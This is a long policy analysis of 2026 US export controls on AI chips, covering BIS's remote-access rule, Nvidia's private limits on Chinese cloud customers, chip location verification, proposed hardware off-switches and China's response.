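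Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) says that BIS will consider how effective each country's export controls are and how well the country works with BIS on enforcement. A Malaysian operator's chances of getting chips therefore depend partly on its government. BIS has also said that it may impose import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion, or lower their status in the export-control system.

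The requirement does not apply to recipients that are based in the United States, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered there, as long as the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. Amazon, Microsoft and Google can therefore keep filling their data centres in Malaysia with chips while local competitors wait for licences. The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* calls this a two-tier environment. Matthias Hendrichs, an adviser to AI companies in Singapore, says in CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions* that the requirement would also affect telecoms companies, research institutes and national AI projects that want to own their chips. Those that rent from an American cloud would be less affected.

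BIS has a reason for the exclusion, since it can reach an American company's managers and bank accounts much more easily than a Malaysian company's. The exclusion also steers customers in five countries towards American providers, which gives those providers a commercial interest in the rule they are helping to apply.

American operators abroad are still subject to part of the rule because, as WilmerHale points out, the exclusion covers only the five-country requirement. If Microsoft rented 1,000 H100s in Malaysia to a Chinese company, the data-centre control would still apply.

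### The dispute over BIS's authority

BIS gets its powers from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers exports of goods, software and technology. WilmerHale doubts that the act authorizes all of the new rule, because part of the rule appears to regulate a service that foreign companies provide outside the United States. BIS had advised for years that its regulations did not cover this service.

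BIS had also supported a bill to give it this power, the Remote Access Security Act, which its sponsors described as extending the 2018 act to cloud access by foreign adversaries. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, but the Senate had not passed it when the rule came out. Critics can reasonably ask why BIS wanted a new law if it already had the authority.

That argument is suggestive but not conclusive, since agencies sometimes ask legislators to confirm powers they believe they have. The rule looks stronger when a server maker is about to ship chips to Japan, because there is an export and BIS has long made licences depend on what the buyer will do with the goods. The 2009 opinion is also less of an obstacle in that case, because it dealt with the rental and not the earlier shipment. The rule looks weaker when the chips have been in Japan for two years and the operator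 signs up a new customer, because BIS has to argue that a change of customer is a transfer of the chips. A court could accept the first use of the rule and reject the second.

The legality of earlier rentals is also disputed. Since 2023 the regulations have required a licence for chips destined "for an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a restricted country. BIS now maintains that these words always covered chips sent to somebody else's data centre if a restricted-country company was the real purchaser, or used more than half of the centre's computing power remotely. On this reading, some rentals that Southeast Asian companies thought were legal had been violations for three years. BIS advises companies in this position to report themselves.

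This older control and the new one cover different cases:

| Data centre | Chinese customers rent | Over 12 million TPP? | Over half of its computing power? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 H100s | 1,000 H100s (15.8 million TPP) | Yes, so the new control applies | No |
| 1,000 H100s | 600 H100s (9.5 million TPP) | No | Yes, so BIS says the 2023 control applies |

Nvidia had adopted a similar test earlier in November, telling data-centre operators that 51 per cent of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*.

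Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past rentals "contestable". The Straits Times goes further, stating that such rentals were legal until November 2026. BIS's guidance of 31 May 2026 gives its claims little support. Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026) reports that the guidance confirmed the 2023 control for overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies. In the same guidance, BIS told genuine data-centre operators that they did not have to stop using their chips because of it.

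BIS can reasonably argue that if a company builds a data centre for a single Chinese tenant, which occupies all of it for years, the chips were "for" the tenant. But nothing in the phrase "for an entity" suggests a threshold of 50 per cent, and an operator who had read the opinions of 2009 and 2014 would have had good reason to think that renting was allowed. A Malaysian company that learned only in 2026 what an American regulation had meant since 2023 had very little notice, in Johnson and Post's sense of the term.

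The way BIS announced the rule adds to the uncertainty. BIS (2026) described it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Christopher Padilla, a former senior Commerce Department official, called this distancing unprecedented, according to UA.News' *US restricts Chinese companies’ remote access to AI chips*, which summarises a South China Morning Post report. BIS must still interpret the rule, decide on licences and defend its interpretations and decisions in court.

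### How governments and companies responded

The rule followed a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company that bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips in two years and runs data centres in Malaysia. American officials suspect Megaspeed of diverting chips to China, which the company denies. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November after reports about his ties to a former Megaspeed executive. Nvidia had lobbied against limits on remote access, arguing that they would backfire on the United States, and Chinese AI companies had been trying to book overseas capacity before a rule arrived, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026).

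John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the rule, saying it closed a loophole China had exploited for years. A spokesman for China's foreign ministry accused Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security" and breaking understandings between the two countries. He promised unspecified "necessary measures". VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* reports both reactions.

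Malaysia promised to comply and opened talks with Washington. It has much to lose, since it approved 123.5 billion ringgit (about $30 billion) of data-centre and cloud projects in the first nine months of 2026. The Malaysian bank CIMB estimated that, at worst, the restrictions could take 0.19 percentage points off economic growth in 2027, if data centres suffer six months of disruption and developers postpone a quarter of the capacity under construction. The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls* also reports that the government would tell operators not to host or serve companies on the American blacklist, the same instruction they would get from their chip suppliers.

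Singapore was more careful about whose law it was enforcing. Its prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said the country does not enforce other countries' export controls but would help American officials carry out checks there, and would act against companies that used Singapore to get round the controls. HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*, another repost, also reports his explanation that most chips recorded as sales to Singapore never enter the country. Singapore accounted for 22 per cent of Nvidia's revenue but used only about 1 per cent of the chips. His ministers began negotiating what they call "trusted access" for legitimate companies. If they succeed, the two governments will decide which Singaporean firms count as trustworthy, and the chip sellers will apply their decision.

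Hendrichs told CNA that data-centre deals in Malaysia had stalled even before the rule took effect, because lenders won't commit money until they know when the chips will arrive. He expected new projects to be delayed by months. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises companies that finance foreign data centres to look into the centres' customers too, which would add banks to the private companies asking who rents the chips.

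BIS put Megaspeed and its Thai and Malaysian subsidiaries on its blacklist the week after it issued the rule. BIS does not appear to have changed the rule. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026), published on 3 December, still gives the original terms.

China may make compliance harder. In May 2025 its commerce ministry warned that companies carrying out American restrictions on Huawei's chips could be breaking China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law. Okun and Viterale think China could treat the new rule the same way. A Singaporean operator would then risk a penalty in China if it turned away a Chinese customer, and would risk losing its supply of Nvidia chips if it kept the customer without a licence. Neither the chip seller's questionnaire nor the operator's contract with its customer can resolve this conflict.

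## Nvidia's own rules for the cloud companies that buy its chips

In the summer of 2026, months before BIS limited what foreign data centres could rent to Chinese companies, Nvidia's sales staff reportedly told cloud companies that at least 51 per cent of their services had to go to non-Chinese customers. No published regulation contained such a figure at the time, so this requirement looks much more like private rule-making than do the questionnaires that chip sellers now send out on BIS's behalf.

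### The evidence for the 51 per cent condition

The Financial Times first reported on 3 November that Nvidia had told its cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, citing five people familiar with the matter. According to Stan's (2026) summary of the report, *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports*, Nvidia gave the instruction orally through its sales force and regional teams, applied it only to new contracts, and had never imposed anything like it before. Two of the sources said it covered customers worldwide, not only in Asia, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia reportedly tells data center customers to trim exposure*.

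Reuters could not immediately verify the report, and Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied it to AFP. Nvidia's statement, quoted in Yeni Şafak's *Nvidia orders partners to cut China exposure*, praised a US policy that encourages cloud companies "to win business everywhere they can". That praise would be odd if Nvidia had just told them to turn some business away.

Two weeks later CNBC described a similar limit, citing two people familiar with private communications. They said Nvidia would not currently sell to customers renting more than half of their chips to Chinese companies (UA.News' *Nvidia restricts chip sales over China leasing* summarises the report). Some such limit fairly likely existed, since two news organisations reported one, but all the sources are anonymous and the two reports may share some of them.

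It is much less clear what the 51 per cent measures. Most accounts say services, TechRadar says revenue in one place and services in another, and CNBC says chips. The difference could decide whether a company passes. Suppose a cloud company rents out 1,000 chips, 450 of them to Chinese customers who pay twice the usual price because they have few alternatives. Chinese customers would use 45 per cent of its chips but provide 62 per cent of its revenue.

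The exemption for existing contracts is also vague. If a company has already rented 800 of its 1,000 chips to Chinese customers and then buys 200 more, it might have to find non-Chinese customers for 102 of the new chips, or for so many that it could never comply. A written rule would normally settle this, but Nvidia's customers had to rely on what a salesperson told them.

On any reading, the condition sets a maximum proportion but no maximum number of chips. A company with 100,000 chips could rent 49,000 to Chinese developers, more than twice the 20,000-chip cluster in the earlier example. A small Malaysian operator with 1,000 chips and a single Chinese tenant would have to find other customers or stop expanding. The condition therefore did little to limit China's total supply of compute, and was better suited to screening out cloud companies that existed mainly to serve Chinese customers.

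### The approved-buyer list and the inspections

In July the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had drawn up a "white list" of approved Asian buyers and that more than half of its previous customers there had failed the first review. Many of those were neoclouds, smaller companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. According to Nair, in *Nvidia halves Asia buyer list in China chip crackdown, FT reports*, Nvidia has stepped up its checks in Singapore, Malaysia and Japan, and its staff now visit data centres, verify contracts and interview end users. The Financial Times relied on three anonymous sources, and Reuters could not verify its report.

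These checks go further than most banks' checks on business customers, since banks seldom interview their customers' customers. Companies that fail can make changes and reapply. But The Next Web's *Nvidia builds a white list* points out that Nvidia has not published its criteria and an honest operator could lose its place because of a shareholder it cannot easily explain.

The US Commerce Department reportedly gave the white list "oversight and political backing". Nobody has reported what the oversight involved, and it could have been anything from an informal phone call to officials approving the names on the list.

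Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company at the centre of the smuggling scandal, show more clearly how official pressure can lead Nvidia to refuse a customer. In May 2025 the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for documents about its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list the next month, according to Engadget's *NVIDIA establishes export control committee following Jensen Huang resignation*. BIS did not blacklist Megaspeed until November 2026, about seventeen months later.

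Nvidia also warned its buyers about the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that had not yet become law. In messages over several months, it told them the bill could expose both them and Nvidia to "legal action" in the United States, according to a CNBC report summarised in Hindustan Times' *Nvidia warns chip buyers of legal risks tied to China AI access*. Nvidia had said in July that the bill could have "a material impact on our business".

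On 17 November, the day after BIS announced its rule, Nvidia's board set up a National Security and Export Control Oversight Committee of three directors, chaired by Suzanne Nora Johnson. Nvidia said the committee would meet at least quarterly, hire outside experts and oversee the existing compliance teams. Engadget asked whether the committee could stop a sale and got no immediate reply. Alex Jacquez of Groundwork Collaborative, an economic think tank, asked how much of it was "theater" for the board and the Trump administration. The announcement gave cloud companies no way to bring a complaint to the committee.

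### Nvidia's 51 per cent and BIS's 50 per cent

Nvidia's condition resembles BIS's test for the "primary" remote user of a data centre. That test, which BIS now reads into its 2023 control, also draws the line at half. The two tests differ in several ways:

| | Nvidia's reported condition | BIS's reading of the 2023 control |
|---|---|---|
| What counts | Services, revenue or chips, depending on the report | Computing power used remotely |
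| Measured across | The cloud company's business | One data centre |
| Whose use counts | Chinese companies, with no published definition | Companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in a restricted country |
| Existing contracts | Exempt | Covered |
| Above the line | Nvidia won't sell | The seller needs a licence |

A cloud company could easily pass Nvidia's test and fail BIS's. If it has 1,000 chips in Malaysia, all rented to a Chinese company, and 2,000 in Japan, all rented to Japanese companies, only a third of its business is Chinese. That satisfies Nvidia, but on BIS's reading the Malaysian site has needed a licence all along.

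No published source shows that either test was based on the other. Nvidia was reportedly using its figure in the summer, and BIS set out its own in November. The Commerce Department's part in the white list would have given Nvidia and the department a chance to discuss their tests, but half is also an obvious threshold that each could have chosen independently.

The exemption for existing contracts suggests that Nvidia was not simply applying the 2023 regulation as BIS now reads it. If Nvidia had thought that data centres with mostly Chinese users were already breaking the law, it would have had little reason to keep supplying those with older contracts.

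### Gaming cards in data centres, and the limit on mining

Nvidia had tried before to control how customers used its products, without any government asking it to. In December 2017 it changed the licence for its consumer graphics cards' drivers, the software the cards need to work properly, to prohibit "datacenter deployment" except for blockchain processing. Universities and small hosting companies had been installing racks of the consumer cards, which could do much of the same machine-learning work as data-centre cards that cost around ten times as much.

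Nvidia said it had not designed its gaming cards for the heat and constant use of a data centre. Many researchers thought it just wanted to sell them its expensive cards, and complained that the licence did not define a data centre. Nvidia then said it did not intend to prohibit research uses below data-centre scale. The restriction stayed in the licence for years and probably kept large, cautious companies away from gaming cards, but smaller companies openly kept renting them out.

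Nvidia wrote its second rule into code. By early 2021 gamers were struggling to find graphics cards, partly because people were buying them to mine Ethereum, a cryptocurrency that then paid its users for doing calculations. In February Nvidia released the RTX 3060, a card that detected Ethereum mining and ran it at about half speed. It later extended the limit to other models, and it sold separate cards to miners. Some gamers were pleased, but others doubted that the limit would help, or disliked a manufacturer deciding how they could use a card they had bought.

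Within weeks Nvidia accidentally published a test driver that removed the limit from the RTX 3060. By that summer miners had software that restored about 70 per cent of full speed on the newer cards, and in May 2022, about fifteen months after the limit was introduced, the mining company NiceHash released a version that restored nearly all of it. Ethereum stopped using mining that September, and Nvidia dropped the limit soon afterwards.

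Both rules were hard to enforce because the customers already had the cards. Miners could spend months working on their own machines, trying to get around the limit. The 51 per cent condition applies to companies that want another delivery, so Nvidia can enforce it by refusing to supply them, without controlling the chips it has already sold.

### What a refused cloud company can do

Nvidia decides what the 51 per cent condition means, checks whether a customer meets it and imposes the penalty, the loss of future chips. To catch breaches, Nvidia relies on its inspections and what customers tell it. It has also made its Fleet Intelligence monitoring software a condition of official partner status, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*.

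A cloud company that thinks Nvidia has miscounted its Chinese customers has no known right of appeal. It could perhaps sue under contract or competition law, but it would have to prove what a salesperson said, and it would be suing a supplier it wants more chips from. The Chinese companies that lose access are in a worse position because they have no contract with Nvidia. BIS at least publishes its rules and accepts comments and licence applications.

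A cloud company can, however, avoid Nvidia's condition by buying from a competitor such as AMD, just as a miner in 2021 could buy an AMD card without the limit. The BIS rule would still apply, because it covers advanced chips from any designer. Some very large buyers are already turning to other suppliers. NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule* reports that JPMorgan puts Nvidia's share of future computing deals with leading AI developers at 39 per cent, down from more than 80 per cent in 2023–2025. Switching would be much harder for a small neocloud whose customers have written their software for Nvidia chips.

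A representative of a Singapore-based cloud provider told the Financial Times that it was hard to find enough non-Chinese customers outside the United States, and that strict enforcement would "definitely hurt business".

A Chinese developer can look for a cloud company that is still below 49 per cent, or buy smuggled chips. A rack of Nvidia's B300 chips reportedly sold for about $2.8 million in China in October 2026, nearly five times the international price of about $600,000.

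### From 49 per cent to none

A week after the BIS rule took effect, CNBC reported that companies selling Nvidia chips had told neoclouds they would get no chips if they rented any of the capacity to Chinese companies. Stan (2026), in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*, attributes this to two people familiar with the matter. The sellers' limit is stricter than the 51 per cent condition. The sellers may not be speaking for Nvidia, but a neocloud that buys from them has to accept their terms.

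The sellers' ban on supplying anyone with a Chinese customer is stricter than both Nvidia's condition and the law. BIS lets a foreign data centre rent Chinese companies the equivalent of about 757 H100s without a licence, provided they use no more than half of its computing power. With a ban, sellers don't have to work out how much computing power a buyer's Chinese customers use.

Nvidia also stopped its manufacturing partners, including Dell and Supermicro, from shipping servers to buyers in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. Three people told the Financial Times that it was unclear whether the halt was temporary, since Nvidia and its partners were still working out how to comply with the BIS rule. The article, republished by CNA as *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*, gives the example of Aolani, a Singapore cloud company that had planned to supply ByteDance, the Chinese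 owner of TikTok. Some of Aolani's bankers stopped issuing about $500 million in credit. Thousands of B300s were up for resale, many originally meant for data centres serving Chinese companies.

### Private rule or anticipated law

The 51 per cent condition can reasonably be called private rule-making. Nvidia apparently chose the figure, applied it in countries where no government had asked for it and no law required it, and enforced it by refusing to sell.

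The 2017 and 2021 rules plausibly served Nvidia's own business by protecting sales of expensive cards and keeping gamers loyal. The 2026 condition is harder to explain without the US government, because it put sales at risk in a very profitable region. Nvidia booked $104 billion of revenue through its Singapore subsidiary in 2025, though some of that came from Taiwan and China. It had also argued publicly against limits on remote access. In April 2025, when a congressional committee was investigating its sales, Nvidia said that it followed the government's directions "to the letter" and that "if the government felt otherwise, it would instruct us" (NBC Los Angeles' *Nvidia says it follows export laws 'to the letter'*).

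The timing also suggests that Washington influenced Nvidia's decision. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026, BIS issued guidance on overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies in May, and by July the Commerce Department was reportedly backing Nvidia's white list. The 51 per cent condition came that summer. Nvidia may have hoped that a mild limit of its own would make a stricter law seem unnecessary, but if so, the attempt failed within months.

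Nvidia may also have had a financial motive. The Straits Times' *Nvidia forms board committee to oversee national security, export controls* cites estimates that Nvidia's commitments to support chip purchases, data-centre leases and other companies exceed half a trillion dollars. If Washington banned Chinese tenants, a cloud company that depends on them could go bankrupt, and Nvidia might have to cover some of the loss. But this risk also comes mostly from what the government might do.

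The more convincing explanation is therefore that Nvidia acted because it expected government pressure, although it seems to have written the details itself. Written instructions from the Commerce Department would make Nvidia look more like an ordinary regulatory intermediary, but none are public. If Washington relaxed its controls and Nvidia kept the 51 per cent condition anyway, that would be stronger evidence that Nvidia makes its own rules. Nvidia seems unlikely to keep the condition in that case, given how much revenue is at stake.

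## Chips that report where they are

Nvidia usually loses track of its chips after it sells them. Its staff can visit a customer's data centre, but they see only what is there that day, and the customer may have prepared for them. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Supermicro with smuggling AI servers to China. Prosecutors say an intermediary in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers, and that some $510 million worth went to China within a few weeks in spring 2025 (Exame, *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático*, 2026). To fool inspectors, the smugglers allegedly put out dummy servers with copied labels and serial numbers, and one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm (Avellar and Grunewald, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, 2026).

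A dummy server can carry a real chip's serial number, but it can't sign a message with the secret key stored inside that chip. Researchers and chip designers want to use those keys to check remotely where chips are.

### Timing a signed reply

A landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known place, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back. The signature shows which chip replied, and the random number shows that the reply is not a recording. The server also measures how long the exchange took.

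No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond, so

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels about 300 km per millisecond, so if the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,500 km away. The limit falls to about 1,000 km if the signal travelled entirely through ordinary glass fibre, where light is about a third slower. Only the 1,500 km figure is a physical limit, because radio links can carry signals at almost the full speed of light. Each millisecond of delay in the network or the chip makes the result less precise by adding 150 km to the maximum distance.

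Suppose the landmark server is in Singapore. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is nearly 2,000 km away, so a valid reply within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is not in Hainan or on the Chinese mainland. It could still be in Malaysia, Indonesia or Thailand. A server closer to China needs a much stricter limit. In Hanoi, about 140 km from China, the server would have to receive the reply in less than a millisecond to rule China out.

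A slow reply proves very little about a chip's location, because a chip that takes 30 milliseconds to reply may be 4,500 km away or on a congested network in the same city. The test can therefore confirm that a chip is roughly where it should be, but it cannot by itself show that a chip is in China.

Using several servers narrows the area where a chip could be. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes methods that turn each delay into an estimated distance, or compare it with past delays to find the most likely region. These estimates are more precise than the speed-of-light limit but less certain, because they assume that signals take normal routes at normal speeds. Avellar and Grunewald warn that an operator could distort the estimates by delaying replies or using unusually fast connections, and that anyone who took over a server could falsify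 its measurements. They suggest keeping a register of where each chip should be and placing many servers near countries where diversion is likely.

The chip also has to be switched on and connected, so the method can't locate chips in transit or in a warehouse, or stolen chips that a smuggler keeps offline. If there is a register of chips, a missing reply is still useful evidence, because an operator with 2,000 registered chips would have to explain why 300 had stopped replying.

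A chip's location also does not show who is using it. If a company in Beijing rented a chip in Malaysia over the internet, the chip would pass the location test every time, so BIS would still need the customer checks in its November 2026 rule.

Researchers have built a basic version for the H100. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip software would cost under $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* gives a figure of less than $1 million over several years for setup and maintenance, although both papers cite the same 2024 report by Brass and Aarne. Both estimates are far below the value of the servers in the Supermicro case.

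Estimates of when the method could be in use also differ. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimated that it would take two to four years and be fairly imprecise. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that it would take about one year, and they rate its effectiveness as high. Their estimate is more recent, and by then Nvidia was working on its own version.

### What Nvidia's monitoring software reports

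In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had built software to estimate which country a chip was in. According to PC Gamer's *Nvidia has built location tracking tech*, the software used the chip's confidential-computing features and the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers. Nvidia presented the product, now called Fleet Intelligence, mainly as a way for data centres to keep their chips working well.

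The customer installs a small program, or agent, on each server. As NVIDIA (2026) explained when it released the software in May, the agent sends readings on power, temperature, chip usage and hardware faults to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. The customer sees these readings on a dashboard. The service also checks that nobody has altered the chip's firmware, its built-in software. Nvidia has published the agent's code so that customers can see what it collects, and says the agent can only read data and cannot change how a chip works.

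The location feature is harder to assess. In version 1.1 of Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide*, customers sort their own machines into "compute zones", such as data centres or countries, and a new machine starts as "Unassigned". The guide does not describe a timing test. A location entered by the customer is only a declaration, so if Nvidia wants the software to catch smugglers, it will have to add a measurement that customers can't enter themselves. When Nvidia announced wider use of the software in November 2026, it had not said how it would verify locations during government audits, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026).

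Fleet Intelligence was originally optional. On 6 November 2026 Bloomberg reported that cloud companies in Southeast Asia now had to join it to become official Nvidia Cloud Partners, a status that brings Nvidia's endorsement and preferred access to chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* notes that Nvidia had not said whether existing partners would also have to join to keep their status. It adds that Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer that uses the software.

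On 30 November Nvidia said it would require all neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. The software then covered more than 100,000 chips (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*), which is few compared with the nearly 900,000 advanced chips Washington had approved for Chinese companies in about six months. Nvidia gave no starting date, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* found no stated penalty for refusing.

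Some of Nvidia's partners seem willing to accept monitoring if it gets them chips. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American company with customers in Malaysia, told Martin that his company would adopt the software if that helped its customers win approval. He was more worried that the new American rules would treat a whole region as suspect.

An owner can still remove the agent without stopping the chips. Nvidia's main threat is to refuse the next order, which is also how it enforces its other conditions for cloud companies. That won't deter a smuggler who only needs to get one large order through.

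### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. That version would give the Secretary of Commerce 180 days after enactment to require location verification on advanced AI chips before export. TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs* quotes the bill as requiring "techniques that are feasible and appropriate" at the time, which would allow signal timing but not require it. Exporters would have to report violations, such as disabled tracking, to BIS. Chip makers would also have to pass on credible information about diversion, and the Commerce Department would study further safeguards, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

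The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously in March 2026. The Senate then included it in its version of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that the Senate version also contained the AI Overwatch Act, which would give Congress more oversight of chip exports, and the Match Act, which would press allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China.

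On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the three bills needed to enter the final defence package, according to unnamed people who spoke to Eastland for *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Congress had not yet released or passed the package when she wrote, but it has passed a defence authorisation bill every year for half a century.

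Eastland describes the requirement as "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism". If the final text allows either, an exporter might be able to comply with software that counts chips and relies on customers to say where the chips are.

An industry group that includes Nvidia had earlier said that tracking was untested and might not be technically feasible. But on 3 December, after senators questioned Jensen Huang at a hearing, the company was promoting Fleet Intelligence as new technology. If the act passes with a short deadline, officials will have little time to design their own system. They may well accept Nvidia's, in which case the company would have written much of the standard for a law it once resisted.

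### From locating a chip to switching it off

A location check only provides information, and somebody still has to act on it. Some researchers have proposed chips that would stop working if they were in the wrong place or lacked permission. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* sorts twenty hardware-related controls by how close they are to use. The ones most relevant here are:

| Readiness | Examples | Could it stop the computing? |
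|---|---|---|
| Usable now | Physical inspections, power monitoring, closing a cloud account | Only closing the account |
| Needs engineering but no basic research | Location checks in software, a register of chips | No |
| Needs research and development | Counting a chip's operations on the chip itself, location hardware that resists tampering, off-switches | Off-switches could |
| Speculative | Training runs that need cryptographic approval from several parties | Yes, before they start |

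The paper rates remote disablement as technically in need of research and development, but politically speculative because many countries would reject it.

The most detailed design for an off-switch, by Petrie, would scatter thousands of small security circuits across the chip, each controlling some part that the chip needs. Each circuit has an allowance that runs down as the chip computes. A signed digital licence tops it up, and if no licence arrives, the circuit stops its part of the chip from working properly. Each circuit takes fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would use at most

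10,000 × 40,000 = 400 million transistors

This is half a per cent of the 80 billion transistors on an H100. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* says 40,000 is probably too few once designers add protection against tampering.

Another proposal, from the research institute RAND, would slow a chip to 1 per cent of its normal performance when its licence ran out. Brass and Aarne describe "region locking", which would disable a chip if nobody could verify its location. This might disable a chip that had lost its internet connection as well as one that had been smuggled.

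Developing chips with these features could take eighteen months to four years, and replacing enough older chips would take about another four years. If work began in 2027, the controls would become widespread between about 2032 and 2035. Location checks could arrive much sooner because some existing chips may need only a software update.

Off-switches would also have to withstand attacks by people who physically possess the chip. The paper expects ordinary companies to look mainly for software flaws. A well-equipped state could open a chip in a laboratory and alter its circuits, but doing that to thousands of chips would be impractical. A flaw secretly introduced during design or manufacture would be more dangerous because it could affect every chip of that type.

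These switches would change who controls a chip. Today, a state that wants to stop a chip has to go through whoever has it. With a licence system, whoever issues the licences could stop a chip on the other side of the world. Nvidia's power over a cloud company would no longer depend on the company wanting to buy more chips.

### Why China questioned Nvidia

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with American limits on sales to China. The regulator cited calls in Congress for tracking features and a claim that American experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology as mature. It published no evidence that the H20 contained such features. The bill raised suspicion even though Congress had not passed it and, as introduced,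 it required location checks but not remote shutdown.

Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. The following week its chief security officer, David Reber, published a longer denial arguing that such permanent flaws would help hackers. He distinguished them from optional software that the user controls, such as a feature for finding a lost phone. When Nvidia announced its monitoring software that December, it again told Reuters that "there is no kill switch" (quoted in TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new GPU location verification feature for AI GPUs to stop smuggling*). But Reber's distinction became harder to maintain once Nvidia decided to require foreign neoclouds to use that software.

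China then tightened its limits on foreign chips. In August 2025 Bloomberg reported that officials were urging companies not to use the H20, especially for government work. In September the internet regulator told large technology companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia had made for China, according to the Financial Times. Reuters reported in November that new state-funded data centres had to use Chinese chips, and that projects less than 30 per cent complete had to remove any foreign chips already installed.

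It is hard to know how much of this was about security. China also wants customers for its own chip makers, and a ban on foreign chips helps them whether or not those chips are safe. The summons came about two weeks after Nvidia said Washington would let it resume H20 sales, when Chinese companies had a new chance to buy American chips. Still, a government could worry about depending on a supplier that another state can give orders to, even if it doesn't believe the supplier's chips contain an off-switch today.

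### Security against trust

The security argument for location checks is fairly strong. The Trump administration requested $450 million for BIS in the 2027 budget, which Avellar and Grunewald think would still leave the agency short of resources. BIS cannot send people to every data centre abroad, and the Supermicro case suggests that visits can fail anyway. Automatic checks would let inspectors concentrate on sites where chips had stopped reporting or failed a proximity check. Avellar and Grunewald also propose asking owners to send randomly chosen chips to an American embassy within 24 to 48 hours. This would be harder to fake, but would require trained staff and secure storage at each embassy.

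There is also a security argument for off-switches. An export licence is hard to reverse once the chips have left, so Washington might approve more sales if it could disable any chips that were diverted. But other people might use the same controls. In 2004 and 2005, unknown intruders used the wiretapping functions that Vodafone's Greek telephone network had for lawful police use to listen to the prime minister and about a hundred others. Someone who stole the keys to a licensing system for AI chips could threaten to stop data centres in many countries at once. A stolen landmark server would do much less harm, since it could give false locations but not stop chips.

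The two kinds of control are harder for a buyer to tell apart. A customer can read the published code of Nvidia's agent, but that code does not reveal everything in the firmware or the chip. Nvidia can also issue updates, and in 2021 it sold graphics cards whose software slowed cryptocurrency mining. A foreign government therefore has to trust Nvidia not to add stronger controls later, even if the US government asks for them.

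Remote disablement would also let disputed decisions do much more harm. BIS now says that its 2023 rule covered some data centres whose owners thought they were acting legally. At present such an owner may lose access to future chips, but can keep its existing ones running while it applies for a licence or argues its case. With an off-switch, officials could shut down the data centre before hearing the owner's case. Any hospital or bank using those machines would suffer, even if it had nothing to do with the dispute.

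*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares this with nuclear inspections. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites with the consent of member states, and it cannot turn off a reactor remotely. Petrie and colleagues suggest that large AI projects could require approval from a majority, or all, of an agreed group of governments, so that no single state would control the system. Nobody has worked out such a system in detail. Under a unanimity rule, any government could block any project, while majority voting would let a group of allies shut out a rival, which China already fears from the United States.

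## Cloud companies that cut off customers

A cloud company can stop a customer's work by closing the customer's account, even if the chips have no off-switch. Providers routinely do this over unpaid bills and spam, and outsiders rarely hear about it. Amazon and Microsoft have also done it in three disputes that became public. None of the three customers developed frontier AI, but both companies host frontier AI developers.

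### Amazon and Parler

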